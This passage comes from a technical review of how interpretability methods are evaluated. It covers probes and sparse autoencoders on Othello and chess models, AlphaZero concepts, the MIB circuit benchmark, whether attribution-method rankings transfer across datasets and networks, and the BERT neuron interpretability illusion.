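Because the linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a complicated, non-linear way. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), Nanda and colleagues overturned this conclusion in 2023 by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, the error rate of linear probes fell below 10%.

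A simplified example shows why the labels matter. Suppose an activation is +1 when a square holds the current player's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. Then +1 means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn. A linear probe trained to detect black discs across both turns finds no consistent relation, even though the activation always identifies whose disc it is.

Researchers know the exact state of the Othello board, but they don't know in advance how the network represents it. A test that accepted only "black" and "white" features would have penalised a method that correctly found "mine" and "yours".

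### Scoring sparse autoencoders on a board

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested sparse autoencoders against known board states, using Othello-GPT and a chess model of the same design. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. For each game, they trained more than 500 autoencoders on activations from the sixth layer.

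Researchers have listed the board-state properties that a good autoencoder should find. Othello has 128, one for each colour on each square, and chess has 768, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each square. For chess, they also listed strategic properties, such as a pin, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one.

Both of their scores use F1, which combines precision (how often the property is present when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the property is present):

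F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

- Coverage finds the single best feature for each property and averages the F1 scores over all the properties.
- Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find every feature with at least 95% precision for a property. In another 1,000 games, it marks the property as present whenever any of those features is active, then computes the F1 score for the whole board.

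Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and one feature is active in 30 of them and nowhere else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.3, so its F1 score is only 0.46. If two other features each detect a different 30 of the remaining positions, the three together have a recall of 0.9 and an F1 score of 0.95. Splitting the knight into several narrower features like this lowers an autoencoder's coverage, even though the autoencoder can still do well on reconstruction.

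The best results follow this pattern:

| What reads the board | Chess: coverage | Reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes show that nearly all the information is in the network, although they have the advantage of being trained on the labels. The autoencoders recover most of the board but rarely give each property its own feature. This comparison doesn't include the network's original activations, so it can't show whether the autoencoders' features are better than those activations. Neither score tests whether the network uses a feature.

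The two scores showed a difference that the usual measures missed. Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features reconstructed activations equally accurately, with equally few active features, but the larger ones recovered more of the board. As with the ECG autoencoders, some of the larger dictionary's gain in coverage may be luck, but the board reconstruction score tests the chosen features on new games.

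The advantage of p-annealing, a new training method from the same paper, was also clearer in these scores than in the older measures. Karvonen and colleagues published their autoencoders, so other researchers can check this result. But the scores cover only the properties the team listed, so a feature for a useful pattern they hadn't thought of earns no credit.

### Othello with larger models

The main argument for expecting these results to hold in large language models is that Othello-GPT is the same kind of network and is also trained to predict the next item in a sequence. To test a wider range of models, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion weights. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their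 error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models' activations without probes, which they considered prone to misleading correlations. They learned a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the two became. Across seven pairs of models, the scores ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%, where 100% is a perfect match. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier probe results that language models learn the Othello board.

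That claim goes too far, because the models were compared with each other and not with the board. Two models could resemble each other because both track which moves have already been played. The models were also trained on only 20,000 games, and when those games were random, 24% to 38% of the models' predicted moves were illegal. Similarity between models that often break the rules is weak evidence that they represent the board correctly. Li and colleagues' intervention is still the better evidence, although it was tested only on a small model.

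Even if the larger models do represent the board, they learned to do so from Othello games alone. A general language model has to represent people, places, grammar and much else, and nobody has a complete list of what its features should be. Othello is also unusually tidy because the moves completely determine the board. So, as with the synthetic tests, a method's failure on Othello is more informative than its success.

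### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess has a much richer vocabulary of concepts than Othello. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for those concepts in DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose network plays better than any person when combined with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it can't have picked up human concepts by imitating people.

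The researchers defined a concept as anything software can calculate from a chess position. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written scores for qualities such as king safety, and wrote another 116 themselves. They trained a linear probe for each concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, which showed when in training and at which layer each concept became readable.

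The AlphaZero study's controls were to train the same probes on the raw input and to try to predict random numbers. The first control matters because AlphaZero, unlike Othello-GPT, receives the board as input, so a probe can count the pieces even if the network has learned nothing.

Many concepts became easier to read as training went on. From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes after the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall score with an R² above 0.75. Opponents' checkmate threats became easier to read towards the end of the network, but the balance of threats was easiest to read in an early layer and then became much harder, so a researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed it. A second training run gave similar results.

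McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe disagreed most with Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to account for this, because its search follows the exchange to the end, but AlphaZero's network apparently does. Stockfish's score was therefore a poor description of what the network computes, and a better probe wouldn't have fixed that.

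Chess thus provides two kinds of reference answer. The rules determine whether a piece is pinned, but a king-safety score depends on who wrote the scoring function. Researchers should report results for the two kinds separately, because a method may score low on king safety only because AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate it differently.

Probes also can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. Changing the concept on the board could separate the two, but the rules of chess make this difficult. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check and changes several other concepts. Changing the activations instead carries the usual risk of putting the network in an unfamiliar state.

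"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" argues that finding human concepts in such a strong network makes it likely that researchers will find them in other networks. This is reasonable for concepts that any good player needs, such as threats. It is less convincing for open-ended tasks such as writing, which can be done well in many ways and may not force a network to use the same concepts as people.

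### Do explanations help people play?

Chess also makes it possible to measure whether people learn from an explanation, because a well-chosen puzzle has one correct answer. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited online workers to solve puzzles about pins and forks (a fork is a move in which one piece attacks two others at once). When participants made a mistake during practice, a computer recommended a move. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third saw an actionable explanation instead, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

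Participants then solved new puzzles without help. Their score for each was:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Someone who needed two moves and 32 seconds, for example, would score 1/√64 = 0.125. The average was 0.129 after actionable explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. Scores were significantly higher after actionable explanations than after empty ones, but not significantly higher than after none. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups, and participants didn't rate the actionable explanations as explaining more.

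The evidence that actionable explanations teach people more is only suggestive. The researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, took too long or contained too many mistakes. The remaining 208 came from only 70 people, so many of the attempts weren't independent.

The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, so the study doesn't test an interpretability method and provides no evidence about faithfulness. Other researchers can still borrow its design. An empty explanation is a better control than no explanation, because it shows whether people benefit from the content or just from receiving a message. Measuring performance also matters, since a satisfaction survey alone would have found no difference between useful and useless explanations.

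### Binding sites in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing ones from the rest of the chain. InterPLM, a 2024 study, applied sparse autoencoders to such a model and compared the resulting features with known binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to another molecule. Records of these sites are incomplete. If a feature is active at an unlabelled position, the feature may be wrong or the site may be unrecorded, so the feature's measured precision may be too low. A match with a known site is also only a correlation. Similar results might hold for general language models, since they too learn from natural data that nobody designed as a test. However, a binding site has a definite place in the chain, whereas an idea such as sarcasm may be spread across a whole paragraph.

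### Mary, John and the altered prompt

Language has no exact state like the position on a chessboard, so researchers often choose sentences with one clearly correct next word. The best-known example is the indirect-object task: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ..." The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

The task is convenient because changing one word reverses the answer. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the model should answer "John". The two prompts have the same length, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. This makes patching easy. Researchers measure its effect using the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two names.

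Suppose "Mary" leads by 3 on the original prompt and trails by 3 on the altered one. The researcher copies the output of one attention head from the altered run into the original run, and the lead drops to 1. Copying that output moved the result by 2 points, a third of the 6-point difference between the prompts.

The task also takes little effort and computing power. Researchers can generate thousands of these sentences by changing the names and objects. Even GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights, completes 92% of them correctly in the tests in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models.

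The choice of altered prompt partly determines what the test measures. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the altered prompt contains a random third name, the task becomes preferring the correct name to a random one. Two groups studying the indirect-object task can therefore be testing different abilities. Researchers know exactly what the correct word is and how the prompts differ, but they don't know which components produce the answer. Researchers have published a circuit for GPT-2 Small, but they inferred it from interventions, so a method that finds different components isn't necessarily wrong.

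### Finding circuits with MIB

To test methods on more than this one task, Mueller and colleagues included four in MIB:

- the indirect-object task, with 40,000 prompts;
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, with about 75,000 prompts;
- 260 multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt;
- about 7,500 school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), divided into an easy and a hard set.

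They chose the first two tasks because many researchers had studied them, and the others because few had. They warn that if everyone works on the same tasks, scores can improve without the methods getting better on other tasks. They tested GPT-2 Small and three newer models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1 with eight billion parameters. They also trained a network with a built-in circuit for the indirect-object task. Some of the test prompts are private.

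MIB has two tracks. The first tests methods that find circuits. It uses a version of the faithfulness score for circuits, with replacement signals from the altered prompt:

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the difference between the logits for the two answers, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. In the Mary and John example, m(N) is 3 and m(∅) is −3. If m(C) is 1.5 for one circuit, f is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Another circuit might leave out a component that works against the correct answer and reach 4.5, giving an f of 1.25. The second circuit performs the task better than the full network, but it reproduces the network's behaviour no better than the first, because both differ from m(N) by 1.5.

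Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores. They measure f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and plot it against size. The performance score is the area under this curve, and the distance score is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Because the scores cover many sizes, a method's result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

The table below shows some of the distance scores (lower is better). The last column shows how well each method separates the connections in the built-in circuit from the rest (higher is better, and guessing would give 0.5).

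| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Llama-3.1, names | Llama-3.1, hard science | Built-in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| The same, averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
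| Similarity of signals, no intervention | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Averaging the gradient estimate over several steps gave the best results across all the tasks and models. Methods that selected whole components did poorly, probably because each component includes many unnecessary connections. The hard science questions were much more difficult than the names task, so testing only on names would have made the problem look nearly solved.

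Exact patching, which the gradient methods try to approximate, performed best on GPT-2 Small but worse than random at finding the connections in the built-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since exact patching is slow, and that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several.

Methods also get better distance scores when they use the same kind of replacement as the test. The basic gradient method scored 0.03 on GPT-2 Small with activations from the altered prompt and 0.29 with average activations, where lower is better. But the method was slightly better at finding the built-in connections with average activations, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.73. A low distance score is therefore good evidence that a circuit reproduces the answer under this intervention, but weaker evidence that it contains the right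 connections.

### Finding a variable

The second track tests whether a method can locate a single quantity inside the network. The researcher starts with a simple program that might describe how the model solves the task. For addition, it might add the last digits, carry a one if necessary, and then add the first digits. The test has four steps:

1. Choose the features that are supposed to hold the carried digit.
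2. Run the model on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and record those features.
3. Run it on 17 + 25, where a one is carried, but replace those features with the recorded ones.
4. Check whether the answer changes from 42 to 32, as the program predicts.

The score is the percentage of such pairs for which the model and the program give the same answer. Mueller and colleagues compared plain neurons (here, single activations) with features from publicly available sparse autoencoders, and learned from training examples which neurons or features to swap. A third method, distributed alignment search, learns new directions in the activations specifically for the variable. The scores below are for the best layer:

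| Variable | Model | Learned directions | Plain neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer, easy science | Gemma-2 | 94 | 99 | 89 |
| Letter of the answer, easy science | Llama-3.1 | 99 | 100 | 94 |
| Position of the answer, easy science | Gemma-2 | 88 | 80 | 70 |
| Position of the answer, easy science | Llama-3.1 | 84 | 82 | 67 |
| Carried digit | Gemma-2 | 35 | 43 | 44 |
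| Carried digit | Llama-3.1 | 65 | 58 | 55 |

Autoencoder features did worse than plain neurons in five of the six rows and one point better in the other, where every method did badly. This counts against sparse autoencoders for locating a known variable, because the features and neurons were selected in the same way. But it applies only to these autoencoders, which had not been trained for these tasks. The learned directions were clearly better only for the position of the answer and for Llama's carried digit, although they had the most freedom to fit the training examples.

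The low scores for the carried digit also show the limits of the reference answer. Researchers know the correct sum, but the program is only a guess about how the model computes it. If Gemma adds numbers in some other way, there may be no carried digit to find, and a good method should score badly. The test also leaves out questions that the model answers incorrectly, so it doesn't show whether a method can explain mistakes.

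### Why the same few tasks keep returning

The need for paired prompts limits which tasks researchers can study. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say most circuit research stays on a small set of standard tasks because such pairs are hard to build. Their software, CircuitKIT, helps users turn their own data into pairs with templates, so they have an interest in presenting this difficulty as the main obstacle.

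CircuitKIT gives the claim some support. Of its 13 methods for finding circuits, 11 require paired prompts. The other two don't, but scoring their circuits with MIB still requires an altered prompt. Seth and colleagues tested six of the 13 methods on several model families, but validated the other seven only on GPT-2 with the indirect-object task.

Pairs are easiest to make when a small edit changes the answer to another known answer. Mueller and colleagues did this for the science questions by changing the letters or order of the choices. This lets researchers study how the model selects an answer, but not necessarily how it retrieves the scientific facts. Pairs are harder to make for behaviour that develops over a whole conversation, such as flattery. Changing one word may have no effect, and rewriting the conversation means its activations no longer line up with the original's.

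There is more reason to expect results from MIB than from Othello to hold in large general models, because MIB's four main models are ordinary language models and researchers also use its ARC questions to assess much larger ones. But even Llama-3.1 with eight billion weights is small compared with commercial systems, and Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 Small may solve tasks by different mechanisms from larger models. All four tasks also have short prompts and short, checkable answers. A method that does well on MIB is a reasonable choice for a similar question about a larger model, such as how it selects an answer from a list. To study a behaviour like flattery, researchers would first have to decide how to alter the conversation, and that decision would affect which components appear to matter.

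## Do rankings of methods carry over from one domain to another?

Researchers who need an attribution method often rely on a ranking from someone else's data and networks. In one large study from 2024, the ranking usually changed when the dataset or the network changed. In another large study from that year, it mostly held within one type of data, such as images, but changed a lot between types. These findings are compatible, because the two teams averaged their scores at different stages.

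### One case at a time

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the Meta-Rank benchmark in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. (This is not the Duan who wrote *ECG-InterpBench*.) It covers eight attribution methods, six convolutional networks and four image datasets: ImageNet photographs, scenes, food and satellite pictures. The researchers ran the deletion test on 13 pairs of network and dataset in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. This gave 26 rankings of the eight methods.

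They compared these rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, calling a correlation above 0.8 strong, one between 0.6 and 0.8 moderate, and anything lower weak. They used three networks on three datasets. The three datasets form three pairs, so comparing each pair on all three networks with both deletion orders gives 18 comparisons. Comparing pairs of networks on the same dataset gives another 18.

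| What changes | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Deletion order | 9 | 0 |

With the network VGG-19, Guided Backprop did very well on ImageNet but came third from last on food. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation came last on ImageNet with one network but did much better with two others.

Two unrelated rankings of eight methods would reach the 0.8 threshold only about 1% of the time, so five strong correlations out of 18 are far more than chance would produce. The rankings are related, but often too loosely to help someone choose a method. If the best method fell to fifth place and the next four each moved up one, the correlation would still be 0.76.

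Rankings changed much less during training. For one network trained on satellite images, the ranking after 200 passes through the data was almost the same as after 100. But saved copies from one training run have a lot in common, so this result doesn't show how much the ranking would change between two runs that start from different random weights. That comparison is needed to judge the differences between networks.

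### Does a better deletion test help?

The deletion test itself may be one cause of the disagreement. In 2022, Rong and colleagues found that retraining after deletion could produce conflicting rankings for the two deletion orders, and they attributed this to clues left by the deleted pixels. Their alternative, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), skips the retraining and fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise, so that the shape of the gap reveals less. In their experiments, ROAD ranked methods consistently across the two orders.

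Duan and colleagues tried ROAD on two of their network and dataset pairs, in both deletion orders. None of the six correlations between the resulting rankings was strong. Four of the six comparisons changed the network and the dataset together, so we can't tell which caused the disagreement. The other two changed only the deletion order, and ROAD was designed to make the two orders agree, so it fell short of that goal too. This small test suggests that a better way of filling in deleted inputs won't by itself make rankings carry over between domains.

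### Seventeen methods on three types of data

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, tested 17 methods with 20 metrics in the LATEC benchmark. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness. The others measure how stable an explanation is under small changes to the input or how concentrated it is. LATEC covers images, volumes (three-dimensional medical scans) and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Each of these three modalities has three datasets and three types of network, one of them a transformer.

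Some methods work only on certain networks, which leaves 135 combinations of method, network and dataset for images, 135 for volumes and 108 for point clouds. Multiplying the total of 378 by 20 metrics gives 7,560. To rank the methods, the researchers did the following:

1. For each of the 7,560 combinations, score 50 inputs and take the median.
2. Within each modality, average these medians over the networks and datasets.
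3. Rank the methods separately on each metric.
4. Summarise each method's ranks over the 11 faithfulness metrics, using their mean and median.

Klein and colleagues report only small differences in ranking between datasets of the same modality. Most methods also kept similar ranks from one type of network to another. Between modalities, the ranks changed much more, as these median faithfulness ranks show:

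| Method | Images (of 17) | Volumes (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| KernelSHAP | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Gradient | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Attention weighted by relevance | 6 | 3 | 13 |

By mean rank, LIME came last on images and narrowly first on point clouds. Klein and colleagues suggest that LIME and KernelSHAP, which both fit a simple linear model, suit point clouds because these have fewer dimensions. They advise against both methods for large, complex inputs.

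The settings make this explanation less certain. LIME scored blocks of 16 by 16 pixels on images but single points on point clouds, so its task changed along with the data. It also learned from only ten altered copies of each input, too few to determine separate scores for the 196 blocks in an image or the 1,024 points in a point cloud. LATEC doesn't include a random ranking for comparison, so LIME's good result on point clouds may partly be due to the other methods doing badly there.

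In the volume results, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods in the same order, which three working metrics would almost never do. The three metrics may have failed to tell the methods apart, leaving the software to break the ties. Counting that order once instead of three times changes LIME's median rank from 9 to 12.

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice. It works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines, and they say it consistently ranks near the top for faithfulness and stability. But its median faithfulness rank on point clouds was only 9 of 14, so the recommendation is much stronger for images.

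### How averaging hides disagreement

Duan and colleagues correlated rankings from single cases, each with one network, one dataset and one score. Klein and colleagues averaged over networks, datasets or metrics before comparing rankings. An invented example with three methods, where higher scores are better, shows how rankings based on averages can agree when those from single cases don't.

| Dataset | Network | Method A | Method B | Method C | Order |
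|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A, B, C |
| Photographs | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | B, A, C |
| Photographs | 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | A, C, B |
| Photographs | Average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A, B, C |
| Satellite pictures | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | C, A, B |
| Satellite pictures | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| Satellite pictures | 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | B, A, C |
| Satellite pictures | Average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A, B, C |

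The ranking of methods changes between photographs and satellite pictures for all three networks, with rank correlations of −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. But each method's average across the networks is the same on both datasets, so a researcher who compared only the averages would report perfect agreement. Method A ranks first overall but is best in only three of the six combinations of network and dataset.

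Averaging ranks over many metrics can also make datasets look more alike than they are. Suppose a method's rank on each of 11 metrics were a random number from 1 to 17. Its average would typically fall within about 1.5 places of the middle rank, 9, on any dataset. Similar averages on two datasets are therefore weak evidence that the datasets agree. This matters for LATEC because its metrics often disagreed. For four methods, including occlusion and DeepLIFT, the metrics agreed significantly better than random ranks in only about 27% of cases. But part of the stability is probably real, because Klein and colleagues also found positive correlations between the rankings for different networks in every modality.

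Aggregation could plausibly explain why the two studies differ, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. The studies also used different methods and networks. Klein and colleagues have published all 378,000 scores, so other researchers could take a single deletion metric, rank the methods separately for each network and dataset, and compute the same correlations as Duan and colleagues. If few of these correlations were strong, aggregation would explain most of the difference.

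Someone with one network and one dataset should give more weight to the result from single cases than to the average. The average is useful for choosing which method to try first when only the modality is known, but it doesn't show which method will perform best on a particular network. The overall scores in MIB have the same limitation.

Meta-Rank's own leaderboard shows how little an overall winner can guarantee. It gives each method a score κ based on how often it beats the others, so that for methods 1 and 2:

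κ₁ − κ₂ = ln[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the share of cases in which method 1 beats method 2. The gradient multiplied by the input came first, with 2.32, and Integrated Gradients came second, with 2.07. The difference of 0.25 corresponds to a P of about 56%, so the winner is only slightly more likely than the runner-up to be the better choice in a given case. Deconvolution, an early method that sends signals backwards through the network, came last with −3.97, three points below the next method. That corresponds to losing to it in about 95% of cases. The leaderboard is therefore more useful for ruling out a bad method than for choosing between good ones.

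Duan and colleagues also hope that more varied cases will reduce the bias that comes from feeding a network damaged images. But averaging only reduces errors that differ from case to case, so if damaged images favour the same kind of map everywhere, the bias will remain however many cases the benchmark includes.

### Eight image datasets

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, also found that results from one dataset may not apply to another. They scored attribution methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets, which ranged from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels to photographs of 224 by 224.

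DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT are closely related, but DeepSHAP takes much more computing power. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images by most metrics. On a set of small colour photographs, the gap was much smaller. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT won on most images by almost every metric. Whether DeepSHAP seems worth the extra computation therefore depends on which dataset is used for testing. The networks also differed across the three datasets, so the dataset may not be the only cause.

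Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the dataset. Gevaert and colleagues trained the same simple type of network on the handwritten digits and on a collection of clothing pictures of the same size. Most methods beat a random map on nearly every metric for digits, but for clothing, Guided Backprop, the methods related to Grad-CAM and several others did significantly worse than the rest. Changing the pictures was apparently enough to change which methods did well.

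The ranking also varied between images from a single dataset. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. For most metrics α was fairly low, although it was usually higher on the digits and clothing datasets. A single case in Meta-Rank is therefore an average over images on which the methods rank differently.

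Some results did hold across datasets. The gradient and Integrated Gradients passed the check that scrambles a network's weights on all eight datasets, and Guided Backprop failed it on all eight. But XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, passed on the digits, the only dataset on which its inventors had run the check, and failed on other datasets.

Unlike Duan and colleagues, Gevaert and colleagues found the scores from the two deletion orders so closely related that they recommend computing only one. The studies may be measuring different things, because Gevaert and colleagues correlated the scores for each method and then averaged over methods, while Duan and colleagues correlated the rankings of the methods. Grad-CAM could usually score well on the same images in both orders, yet beat Integrated Gradients in only one of them. A researcher choosing between methods therefore still has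 a reason to compute both scores.

### Newer results, including text and time series

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026) is a benchmark that tests 11 methods on eight image networks, using one set of 1,000 images. It applies the Friedman test, which checks whether the methods' average ranks across the networks differ by more than chance would explain. After correction for testing five scores, the differences in rank were not significant for either faithfulness score, although one came close (p = 0.055).

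The test's statistic, χ², also gives the average rank correlation between two networks. For k methods and N networks without ties, it is:

average correlation = [χ² / (k − 1) − 1] / (N − 1)

The two faithfulness scores have χ² values of 8.6 and 22.9, so the average correlations are −0.02 and 0.18. A score for how concentrated the maps are has a χ² of 61.6, so its average correlation is 0.74. A method that produces sparse maps for one network will probably do so for another, but its faithfulness rank carries over poorly. These results support those of Duan and colleagues on networks. They don't test whether rankings carry over between datasets, because the images stayed the same.

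Rankings can change even when the network and images stay the same. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods in a deletion test depends heavily on what replaces the deleted parts. Gevaert and colleagues found less sensitivity to the replacement on ImageNet. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, scores using the dataset's average colour had a correlation of 0.85 with scores using random values. When they instead added the most relevant pixels to a blank image, the correlation was only 0.54. Two studies that use different replacements may therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to their domains.

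There is less evidence on text. *DeepFaith* (2025) compares methods on 12 image, text and table tasks, using ten faithfulness metrics. Even averaged over the ten metrics, feature ablation's rank was 3.5 on one of the six text and table tasks and 8.5 on another. In *ABE* (2025), a method called FIG did best on text classification but poorly on tasks that combine images with text, where a method designed for such tasks did best. Both papers present new tools and don't set out to test whether rankings transfer. No one seems to have compared single cases on text yet, as Duan and colleagues did on images.

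On tables, *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes its own method, reports that no method dominates across the conditions it tests. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that the gradient and Integrated Gradients nearly tied for the best result on silhouettes by one measure. The two were further apart on their table data, where the test favoured the gradient by design.

On time series, the result can depend on the class. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) deletes 2% of a series at a time on four public datasets and describes differences between classes in the same dataset. This could happen if, for example, a sensor reads zero when a machine is off and the test replaces deleted values with zero. Deleting parts of an "off" recording would then change nothing, so every method would look equally bad on that class, and the overall scores would depend on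 how many "off" recordings the dataset contains. A follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), studies the problem on synthetic series with planted features.

The six ECG models kept a fairly stable order across two groups of patients, but this gives little reason to expect rankings of interpretability methods to carry over from one domain to another, because that ranking compared models.

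### Size, locality and network type

Input size probably explains part of the pattern. Methods such as LIME estimate a score for every part of the input from a limited number of altered copies, which gets harder as the number of parts grows. In the tests by Gevaert and colleagues, the three datasets of large photographs gave more similar results than the datasets of smaller images. But the digits and clothing pictures were the same size and still gave different results, so matching input size isn't enough to make results agree.

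A second factor may be locality, meaning whether the evidence is in one compact area or spread over many small ones. Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit a large, solid object better than scattered details. Gevaert and colleagues found that, on all three datasets of large photographs, coarse methods did well on some metrics where fine-grained methods did badly, and vice versa. If locality matters, a ranking from chest X-rays with enlarged hearts might apply better to photographs of large objects than to X-rays with thin lesions. None of these studies tested that prediction.

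The choice of network affects rankings most for methods that depend on the network's internal structure. In Klein and colleagues' tests on images, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, ranked fourth of 14 for faithfulness on convolutional networks but 14th of 17 on transformers. Expected Gradients came first on both. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation also changed more than most methods, partly because the researchers had to use different propagation rules for transformers. Using the same broad type of network doesn't guarantee the same ranking, since Grad-CAM went from third of 14 on images to last on volumes even within convolutional networks.

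LATEC can't separate the effects of these factors, because its modalities differ in input size, locality, network design and method settings. Researchers could change one factor at a time, for example by shrinking the same photographs from 224 to 32 pixels a side and training the same type of network on each version. They would need several training runs at each size to measure how much the ranking changes by chance. Shrinking also erases fine detail, so they would need a second experiment that keeps the image size fixed and spreads the same amount of evidence from one compact patch across many scattered ones.

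## How can a finding from a single setting mislead?

A claim about a single network, like a ranking of methods, may not hold in every setting. It can look right on one dataset and turn out to be wrong on another, even though the network is the same. It can also depend on details of the measurement or on what researchers compared a method with.

### One neuron with several meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to run many sentences through the network, collect the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For neuron 221 in the last layer, three of the collections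 suggested three different meanings:

| Text collection | What the strongest sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and describe an event |
| Novels | A character takes out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie |

A researcher who had used only the Quora questions would probably have concluded that the neuron detects questions about songs.

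People can see patterns in almost anything, so Bolukbasi and colleagues included a control. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of four collections. A set held the strongest sentences for a neuron, the strongest sentences for a random direction in the activations, or a random selection. Annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were strongly activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, 27 of the 33 for random directions, and 4 of the 29 random selections. So the patterns were mostly real, but they appeared about as often for random directions as for neurons, which makes finding one weak evidence that the network uses that particular neuron for a concept. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

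This probably happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours, so they tend to share a topic. In another collection, a different group of neighbours lies furthest along the same direction.

A small share of the links between neurons and words do seem to hold across collections. For each of 915 common words and symbols, the researchers divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Within a single collection, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.6% of pairs showed a steady rise in all four collections or a steady fall in all four. That is still more than the roughly 0.06% expected if the collections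 were unrelated, which comes from multiplying their separate rates.

Checking a second text collection would have shown that the song interpretation was misleading, with little extra work because BERT needs no retraining. But the second collection has to be different enough from the first. The trends ran in the same direction for 10.7% of pairs in the two Wikipedia sets, compared with 5.9% in the Wikipedia passages and the novels, so a researcher who checked one Wikipedia set against the other would have overestimated how often the trends agree across texts.

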